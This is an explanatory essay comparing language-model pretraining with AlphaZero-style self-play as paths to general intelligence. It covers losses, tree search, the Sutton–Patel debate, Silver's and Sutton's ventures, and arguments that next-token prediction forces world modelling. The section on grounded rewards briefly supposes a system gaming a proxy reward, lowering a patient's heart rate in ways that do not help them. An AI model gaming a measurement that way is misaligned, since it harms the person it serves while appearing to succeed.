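# Can language models reach general intelligence by learning from real-world data? A comparison with AlphaZero-style self-play

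## The question and the two kinds of training signal

Developers train large language models to predict text. Much of that text records things that people saw, did or measured, so the correction for a wrong prediction often traces back to an event in the world. Suppose a hospital report gives a patient's blood ammonia as "normal" and the model had expected "elevated". Training then changes the model slightly because of the amount of ammonia in that patient's blood. This example comes from *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. Its designers gave it the rules, and it was corrected by the results of games it played against itself.

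The question is whether a system can reach general intelligence by predicting real-world text, or whether at some point it has to learn from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did. Neither method looks sufficient at first sight. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level of play within 24 hours, but its information is limited to board positions. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject people have written about, although it gets all its information second-hand.

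### How a network learns

AlphaZero and language models both use neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers describing an input into numbers describing an output. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are called parameters, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, had 175 billion of them. A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, plus a forecast of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

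The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. To improve them, training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output was. For a language model, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 1.6 if that probability was 20 percent, about 0.36 if it was 70 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent. For AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result, the loss is $(z-v)^2$, where $v$ is the forecast and $z$ is the actual result. A forecast of +0.5 therefore has a loss of 2.25 if the game ends in defeat ($z=-1$). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adds a term that pulls the network's move probabilities towards the moves that came out ahead in the program's look-ahead search.

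For every parameter, the computer can calculate whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and by how much. Together, these values give the gradient, which shows the direction in which each parameter should change to reduce the error on that example. Training moves all the parameters a tiny step in that direction and goes on to the next example. Any medical knowledge or chess openings the network ends up containing are there because they reduced the loss, not because someone wrote them in.

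The two systems are alike so far, and the term for moves in AlphaZero's loss even has the same mathematical form as a language model's loss. They differ in where their training signal, the information used to decide how a system should change, comes from. A language model gets the right answer from a document that somebody wrote, while AlphaZero gets it from a game it has just played.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, which needs no labeling because it already contains the answers. The result is a base model. During pretraining, the model does not act on anything, and its predictions do not change the text that follows.

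Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and either receives a reward or doesn't, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, describe it similarly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), as a system adapting its behaviour from its experience of interacting with its environment. A reward contains much less information than a correct answer. A lost game of chess shows that something went wrong, but not which move was at fault or what the better move would have been. AlphaZero's version is self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents or problems and learns from the results. One attraction is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

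### Three senses of "feedback from the world"

People on all sides of this debate say that a system needs feedback from the world, or "ground truth", but they mean at least three different things by it.

Recorded feedback is text in which people report what they observed, such as the ammonia reading, a ship's log or a bug report. It contains information about the world, including the consequences of actions, but the model did not take those actions.

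Formal feedback comes from a set of rules that determines whether an answer is right, such as the rules of chess, a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof), or the tests a programmer writes for a piece of code. The system is graded on its own attempts and can make as many as its computers allow. AlphaZero, for example, trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions each. But this feedback gives the system no information about the world outside the rules.

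Live feedback is the result of a system acting on something outside itself. For example, an experiment fails or a customer makes a purchase. Silver and Sutton's examples include a health assistant that learns from a user's resting heart rate and a language tutor that learns from exam results.

| Sense | Typical source | Information about the world beyond the rules? | Depends on the system's own actions? |
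| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | A medical report | Yes | No |
| Formal | A game result, a proof checker, a test suite | No | Yes |
| Live | An experiment, a sale, a patient's recovery | Yes | Yes |

Live feedback has both properties, but it is usually slow and expensive to get. A program can finish a game of chess against itself in seconds, while a patient takes days or months to recover.

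Some cases are hard to classify under this scheme. Developers often train language models on ratings, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. The rating depends on what the model wrote, but the rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, as when an expert approves a cake recipe, and distinguish it from human feedback on consequences, such as a user's report that the cake tasted good. Simulators are also hard to classify. A materials simulator is a set of rules, so its results are formal, but people wrote those rules from observations of real materials, and the results are only as reliable as those observations.

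Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. Silver and Sutton do this when they count measurements from a materials simulator among the signals that arise from the environment itself. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. This is an impressive result about formal feedback, but it is much weaker evidence about learning from heart rates or carbon dioxide levels, where no checker can verify an answer in a fraction of a second.

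The same shift in meaning occurs in the best-known exchange on the subject. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models have "no ground truth" because nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. Patel objected that predicting the next token and then updating on the error is a test against the truth. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what the model does.

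Both have a point. Patel is talking about recorded feedback, since the report does contain the word "normal" and pretraining does correct a model that expected something else. Sutton is talking about live feedback, which pretraining doesn't contain. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later granted that pretraining teaches a model what a person was likely to say. He then used "ground truth" to mean success at solving Mathematical Olympiad problems and writing working software, where the checks are largely formal. Sutton had already set mathematics aside during the interview, arguing that working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas the empirical world has to be learned.

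Even with clearer terms, Sutton would still think that human records are the wrong place to start, and Patel would still think that they make later learning from results possible. But they would then be disagreeing about how far one kind of feedback can substitute for another, which is a question that evidence can bear on.

### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform most intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. This is a working definition, since there is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) acknowledges.

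Rival definitions of general intelligence differ in ways that matter for the comparison with AlphaZero. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts them by the range of tasks they cover and by whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or be able to learn them. A vast store of human knowledge helps a system much more on a test of what it can already do than on a test of how quickly it learns something new.

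*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10 percent, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, though newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. By that definition, a model could pass every exam and still not be very intelligent if it needed far more practice than a person to do so.

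Sutton told Patel that he likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting tokens is not a real goal because it does not change the world, so a pure text predictor does not meet this definition, however well it performs on tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that the goals need not be the system's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would drop the word "general" altogether. In a paper with Goldfeder and other colleagues, he argues that people are specialists too, adapted to what mattered in their evolution, and that the better target is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any important task.

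Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies the main families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems replace human labour. One author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results might well differ for the systems of late 2026. The finding that definitions can disagree about the same system is more robust.

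"General" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a training method or the system it produces. AlphaZero's method is general, since the same algorithm learned three games with almost no adjustment. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A language model is itself general, since a single network can summarise a contract and debug a program. Silver and Sutton are making a claim about the method when they hold up AlphaZero as a model for the future. The narrowness of the original program does not refute that claim, nor does its strength at chess show that the method would work on an open-ended task.

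### Both signals in the same systems

The leading systems of 2026 use both kinds of training signal. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview in the AI publication Transformer, developers pretrain their models on text and then apply reinforcement learning, increasingly on tasks such as coding and mathematical proof where a program can check the answer. Transformer credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes significant gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to systems that generate intermediate steps before they answer. Formal feedback is plentiful in mathematics and coding.

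Comparing a pure text predictor with a pure self-player would therefore tell us little about the systems people are building. It is more useful to ask which training signal produces a model's abilities and which will limit them, and the answers can differ. Pretraining might supply nearly all of a model's abilities, while a shortage of reliable verifiers (anything outside the model that can check an answer) limits how far it can improve. Or trial and error might turn out to be the main source of ability, and later systems might not need the human text that current ones start from.

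There are three main positions on this question. Silver and Sutton argue for learning from a system's own play and experience. The argument for prediction is that a model cannot predict real text well without learning how the world behind the text works. Patel defends combining the two, with human records as the starting point for trial and error. The three positions differ on five points: whether human data caps a model's ability, whether self-play works without explicit rules, whether text contains enough information about the world, how much a system learns from each example, and whether models can get feedback from the world after pretraining.

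## The case for learning from one's own play and experience

AlphaZero started with random moves and, without human examples, became stronger than the best specialised programs at chess, shogi and Go. Silver and Sutton think AI systems can get past the limits of human knowledge in a similar way, in science and medicine as well as in games. Whether they are right depends partly on what made AlphaZero improve and how much of that exists outside board games.

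### How AlphaZero improves without a teacher

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that played only Go. Both repeat the same four steps:

1. The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs its move probabilities, $p$, and its forecast of the result, $v$.
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position by simulating possible sequences of moves, using $p$ and $v$ as a guide. It returns improved move probabilities, $\pi$, and the program picks its move from them.
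3. The game ends, and the rules give the result $z$ for the player whose turn it was, with a draw counting as 0.
4. Training changes the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. The new network then plays the next games.

Most of the work happens in the search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the evaluation to a running average for every move along the line. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing which line to follow. At each position, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score on

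$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum is the total number of simulations over all available moves, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often. The search therefore mostly follows the network's guesses at first, then shifts to mostly following the values it has found.

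Suppose there are three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and the search finds average values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so the second move is slightly better than the network's probabilities implied. With $c = 1$, after 100 simulations split 50, 30 and 20 in line with those probabilities, the scores are 0.248, 0.297 and 0.245, and the next simulation takes the second move. Most later simulations also take that move, until its exploration term is close to zero. If the average values don't change, all three scores are about 0.22 after 800 simulations split 200, 520 and 80.

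The improved probabilities are simply the shares of the visits, so $\pi = (0.25, 0.65, 0.10)$. The network's favourite was the first move, and the search has replaced it with the second. Suppose also that the network's forecast was $v = 0.2$ and that the player went on to win, so $z = 1$. The loss is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term, known as regularisation, is a small penalty on large parameters $\theta$, which makes the network less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training games. The value loss is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The policy loss is $-(0.25\ln 0.5 + 0.65\ln 0.3 + 0.10\ln 0.2)$, or about 1.12. It could not fall below 0.86 even if the network matched the search exactly, because the search spread its visits over three moves. The update raises the second move's probability, lowers the other two, and moves the forecast closer to a win.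 One update changes the network very little, but AlphaGo Zero's first training run made 700,000, each averaged over 2,048 positions.

This works because the network plays far better with search than without it. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating (the standard scale for comparing players) of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, while the full program with search was rated 5,185. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time. Training teaches the network to predict, without searching, what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. Searching with the improved network then produces still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

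A system that learns only from its own judgements could reinforce its own mistakes. The result $z$ guards against this because the rules determine the winner regardless of the network's forecast. The program also has to keep trying moves it currently rates poorly. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one.

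"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did use. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, and its search used them to work out which position would follow a move and to score finished games. Its network matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections, since chess does not have those symmetries, but it still needed the rules. A learner in a hospital has no equivalent program that returns the exact consequence of every possible treatment.

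### What the two programs achieved

The match results are lopsided. The chess, shogi and later Go figures come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the journal version of the AlphaZero work.

| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 100–0 |
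| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a world champion program | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a world champion program | Won 91.2 percent |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61 percent |

AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four. AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master is more informative, because Master had the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and used features designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero also beat a version of its own network trained only to predict expert moves, which bears on whether learning from human data limits how well a system can play.

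AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after two. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, which suggests that the network had learned which moves were worth considering. The comparison is imperfect because Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero also had four TPUs. But Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of hardware it was built for, and AlphaZero still won when they cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's.

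The short training times are a little misleading because they don't reflect the amount of hardware used. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and only 16, of a newer generation, to train the networks on them. Self-play uses computation instead of collected human examples, and it is worthwhile when a computer can play out a complete attempt quickly.

Self-play can recover knowledge that people took centuries to build up, and can add to that knowledge. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, much as human beginners do. It later found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. But it didn't understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn in Go, until much later in training. This suggests that it was not just learning in the same order as people at a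 faster rate. AlphaZero discovered the common human chess openings by itself, and in several games against Stockfish it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage.

### From board games to streams of experience

Silver and Sutton do not claim that this approach has already worked outside games. In their history of the field, programs like AlphaZero belong to an "era of simulation" that solved closed problems with exact rewards but never moved on to open-ended ones. Language models made that move by learning from text and gained a very wide range of abilities, but they argue that the ability to discover new knowledge independently was lost in the process. The "era of experience" is meant to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery.

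Silver and Sutton want a new source of data partly because they think useful human data is running out. They wrote in 2025 that developers had already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon would. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel because it gave the field a quick start but cannot last. Silver and Sutton think that generating artificial data by a fixed procedure would not solve the problem, because a system that keeps improving will outgrow the procedure. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its games became more demanding as it became stronger.

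Their other reason is that even an endless supply of human data would lack proofs that nobody has found and would include people's mistakes. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver argues that a model that learned from a society of flat-earthers would share their belief unless it could test it in the real world.

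This is a good argument against copying people's conclusions, but a weaker one against learning from their records, because a record can contain observations that its author misunderstood. Sailors who believed in a flat earth could still have written down that a ship's hull disappears before its mast. A system that learned from enough such reports might find that a round earth predicts them better. But it could not obtain a measurement that nobody had made, and many scientific disputes depend on such measurements.

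Silver and Sutton want a system to have a continuous stream of actions and observations that lasts for months or years, instead of today's short conversations. A health assistant, for instance, would follow a user's sleep and activity and adjust its advice as trends emerged. It could recommend something with no immediate benefit, or even a short-term drawback, if that led to better health later. Besides writing to people, an experiential system might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

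The system would also plan with a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict how its surroundings behave. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would respond, then compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model. The world model would serve some of the same purposes as the rules of chess in AlphaZero's search. The large difference is that the system has to learn the model, which can be wrong.

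Rewards are the hardest part to carry over from games. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences instead of relying on an expert's opinion of it. If experts grade the answers, the system cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. That objection is persuasive, but a measurement can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. In Go, the result $z$ is exactly what the player wants, whereas a resting heart rate is only a proxy for health. A system that optimized it hard enough could find ways to lower it that don't help the patient.

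"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes letting users guide the reward. A second neural network would turn a goal such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination over time, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee that the system's aims would match the user's, and it presents the design as a sketch without testing it in an experiment.

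Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that learning from real-world experience can be slow. A drug trial takes time, however clever the drug's designer is. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it might slow AI's self-improvement. It is also a serious handicap for the method, since AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million complete games for its first training run.

Evidence for the wider claim still comes mostly from tasks where a computer can supply the reward. In the abstract of his November 2025 talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) called the transition "inevitable" and gave three examples: AlphaZero, the mathematics system AlphaProof, and DiscoRL, which discovered reinforcement learning algorithms that he rates above any designed by people. These are strong results, and DiscoRL extends the idea from learning a task to learning how to learn. But *The next leap in AI depends on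 agents that learn by doing*, a 2025 Decoder article on the essay, suggested that the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning may be generalising to problems without a clear right or wrong answer.

### Sutton's argument against starting from imitation

The arguments so far do not rule out starting with a language model. AlphaProof began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton point out that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. Sutton took a harder line in his 2025 interview with Patel, where he said he thinks imitating people is the wrong place for a system to start.

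Patel had offered Sutton the usual defence of language models, which is that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning sensible starting beliefs about how to approach a problem. The model then gets some answers right, and trial and error can build on those. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a first guess about something that can turn out true or false. In reinforcement learning, an action is right if it leads to reward, so the system can check advice that a person gives it. He argued that a model that has only learned what people say has no goal, so no answer is better than another and its supposed prior knowledge isn't knowledge of anything.

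Sutton applied the same test to prediction. When a person's prediction fails, the surprise changes what they expect next time. A deployed language model can forecast a user's reply when asked, but an unexpected reply does not change its parameters. Patel objected that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a math problem and start over. Sutton did not accept this as the kind of prediction he meant.

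His deeper complaint is that ordinary life doesn't provide examples of the right action. During training, a language model is given the word that a person wrote next. After deployment, nobody gives it the correct next action, so it can't keep learning in the same way. An animal doesn't face this change, because from birth onwards it learns by acting and seeing what follows.

Sutton thinks human infants learn like this too. They wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone giving them targets to copy, and he says psychologists don't recognise imitation as a basic animal learning process. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that young hunters have to copy their elders because nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Sutton agreed, but called such learning a small addition to prediction and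 trial and error. He thinks fully understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to human intelligence.

The two of them disagree about what needs explaining. Squirrels are a reasonable animal to study if the question is how a creature copes with a world it has never seen. Patel's question is how a species came to make semiconductors, and imitation and written records can hardly be a minor part of the answer. His question is more relevant if general intelligence means the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, but that does not show that copying has to come first.

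Sutton's alternative has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that identifies the current situation, and a world model that predicts the results of actions. The value function helps the system learn to pursue goals that take years to reach. A founder may wait ten years for a company to pay off, but signing an important customer immediately raises the estimated chance of success, and that rise can reinforce the actions that led to it. Sutton invented this method, called temporal difference learning. He told Patel that AlphaZero used it, although Silver and colleagues describe training AlphaZero's value function on the final result of each game.

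The design also addresses a common worry about reinforcement learning, that a single reward contains too little information to teach a system much. Sutton replies that the reward is a small part of what the system learns from, because its world model learns from everything the system senses, whether or not a reward arrives. His proposal therefore goes considerably beyond AlphaZero, which was given the rules of its games and did not need to learn how its world worked.

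Sutton also argues from history. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods which rely on search, learning and growing computer power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Language models fit both descriptions, since they use vast amounts of both computing and human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add experience afterwards, Sutton conceded that this is not wrong in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become too attached to the human-knowledge approach to leave it.

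That prediction is based on past cases, and he qualified it later in the same interview, calling the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. He also acknowledged to Patel that no current method reliably makes a network generalise well from one situation to another. When networks do generalise, he said, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. If so, a system that learned from experience would need that missing method as much as a language model does.

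### Simulated worlds or the real one

Silver and Sutton have since gone to different companies with different ideas of where the experience should come from. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, describes a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn inside a simulated world made for the purpose, without imitation or pretraining on human text. In an announcement by NVIDIA, the chip company helping to build Ineffable's computing systems, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of AI, building systems that know what people know.

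Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. Their view starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. A system's knowledge is therefore an approximation that it has to keep updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they regard synthetic data as "a big mistake". Sutton had used the same hypothesis with Patel to explain why new employees take time to become useful. The world contains far too many details for anyone to have taught them in advance about their particular clients and colleagues.

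The disagreement is about formal and live feedback. A simulator lets a system make millions of attempts quickly and at no risk to anyone, which made AlphaZero possible. But people have to write the simulator, so Silver's flat-earth argument applies to his own company's plan. A simulator written by flat-earthers would have a flat earth in it, and no amount of experience inside it would reveal the error. A defender of simulation could answer that the system needs to learn only general skills there, such as how to explore and test hypotheses, and can learn the facts afterwards in the real world. Nobody has yet shown that such skills transfer widely enough.

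Oak Lab avoids this problem, but it has to learn at the pace of real events. Sutton's partial answer is that digital learners can share what they learn. Each child has to start from the beginning, whereas an AI system could learn something once and pass it on to every later copy. He told Patel that this saving would matter much more than learning from people. Many copies could also gather experience at the same time, though they would still have to wait ten years for a ten-year outcome.

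Both plans need new methods, and investors have heavily funded Silver's. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover reinforcement learning algorithms. In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that the company had also arranged for computing power from Google Cloud, including NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips.

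The forecasting company FutureSearch looked for public output from Ineffable and found no papers, benchmarks, demonstrations or timeline. Its median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, and it gives a 33 percent chance that the first headline result will come from games or other simulated environments. Its median date for a model that competes with the leading ones is June 2035. These are one forecaster's guesses about a secretive company less than a year after its founder joined, so they are weak evidence about whether the method can work.

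Oak Lab has so far described goals. Sutton and Javed want a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They say that networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn something new is "totally curable" with ideas from their own research. This claim bears directly on continual learning in language models. Sutton also estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, a larger share than his remarks to Patel about starting in the wrong place might suggest.

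## The case for learning from predictions about real text

Sutton thinks a language model learns what people say instead of what happens. Defenders of pretraining reply that people often write something down because it happened, so a system that predicts their words well enough has to learn about the events behind them.

Leo Gao, a member of the research collective EleutherAI, set out an early version of this argument in *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020). He conceded that GPT-3 was no more a general intelligence than AlphaGo or the chess computer Deep Blue, since each was good at one thing. But he thought language was a special case because it contains information about the whole world, not just a board as in a record of a Go game, so a system that improves at language may also improve at modelling the world.

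Gao's reasoning depends on the order in which a model learns. Spelling and grammar affect almost every word, so mistakes in them add the most to the loss, and training corrects them first. After that, the model can reduce its loss only by learning subtler skills, such as staying on topic, avoiding contradictions, and eventually predicting how people and objects behave. Gao imagined each of these closing half of the remaining distance to the lowest loss any model could reach. That minimum, the entropy of the text, is above zero because language is partly random, and even a perfect model could not always predict which of two synonyms a writer will pick.

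Gao also suggested combining such a model with the kind of search AlphaZero uses. A program could use the model to predict which actions are possible and how much reward a sequence of actions would bring, then compare the sequences by tree search. The language model would replace the rules of chess. His example was an agent that buys paperclips on eBay. He thought GPT-3 was too bad at predicting consequences for this to work. He considered his riskiest assumption to be that larger models would do much better.

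### What a model learns from one word

In the ammonia example on the If Anyone Builds It website, a patient becomes confused and develops tremors on the third day in hospital. Before seeing the word "normal", the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to various other words, which the calculation below treats as a single outcome.

Before it outputs probabilities, the network gives each possible token $i$ a score $s_i$, which can be any number. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the token that actually came next is $k$, then

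$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y_i$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all the others. The last expression is the gradient on the scores. It is simply the probability that the model gave each token minus the probability that would have been right with hindsight.

| Next word | Probability $p$ | Actual outcome $y$ | Gradient $p-y$ | Probability after one exaggerated step |
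| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "elevated" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| "normal" | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats (the unit for a loss that uses natural logarithms). Training moves the scores against the gradient. The last column shows a step of size 1, which raises the score for "normal" by 0.8, lowers the score for "elevated" by 0.7 and reduces the loss on this word to 0.69. Real steps are far smaller. The parameters that produce these scores also help produce predictions about other patients, so the correction can carry over to reports the model has not seen.

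A report on one patient shouldn't change a model's predictions about medicine very much. Over many similar reports, the corrections cancel out once the model's probabilities match how often each word appears. To reduce its loss further, the model has to use differences between the patients. Suppose that half of the patients have elevated ammonia and half have normal levels. A model that uses only this overall rate has an average loss of 0.69 when it predicts the result. Now suppose that half of the patients have a history of liver disease, and that ammonia is elevated in 90 percent of them but in only 10 percent of the rest. A model that uses each patient's history has an average loss of 0.33, so learning how liver disease relates to ammonia cuts its loss by about half.

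It could store this as a link between two phrases without representing a liver. In a follow-up essay, *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021), Gao explained why such a link might stop being the easiest solution. A random choice between heads and tails is enough to model a list of coin tosses, but for a detailed video of a toss, it may be easier to simulate the coin and work out what the video should look like. Similarly, a system that models only word patterns has to learn encyclopedia articles and tweets almost separately, while one that models the people who write them can use much of the same knowledge for both. Gao called this personal intuition and said there was little experimental evidence either way.

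AlphaZero's updates contain information about the consequences of moves in a game, but none about medicine, physics or people. If the human liver worked differently, the hospital report might have contained a different word and the language model would have received a different correction, but AlphaZero's training would have been exactly the same.

Self-play has the advantage that the result of a chess game is never wrong, whereas real text can report a wrong blood test result because a laboratory mixed up two samples.

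### Why predicting a report is harder than writing it

A doctor who writes "normal" in a report has seen the laboratory result. A language model predicting that word has to infer the result from the symptoms and whatever else the report has mentioned so far. Predicting a sentence can therefore require knowledge that its writer didn't have.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, built a general argument on this asymmetry. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) He asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and to consider whether that task could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write such a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. The predictor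 is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict that 89 comes next. Factoring is tedious when the primes are small, and when they are large enough, no known method can do it in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky's other cases are closer to ordinary text. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict what the experiment found, and to predict a news story, it has to predict events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A person misspells a word easily, but predicting the misspelling requires knowing that person's habits. An observer could do this without sharing the person's spelling problems. Yudkowsky concluded that models learn to predict human error, which is different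 from learning to be equally error-prone.

To predict a text well, a model may also need to understand more than its writers did. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives the hypothetical example of doctors recording cases of a new disease that they don't understand. They note that patients who farm bats arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. To predict the next case accurately, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, although the notes contain no such theory. This possibility matters most to the argument because it would be a way to get new knowledge from old records.

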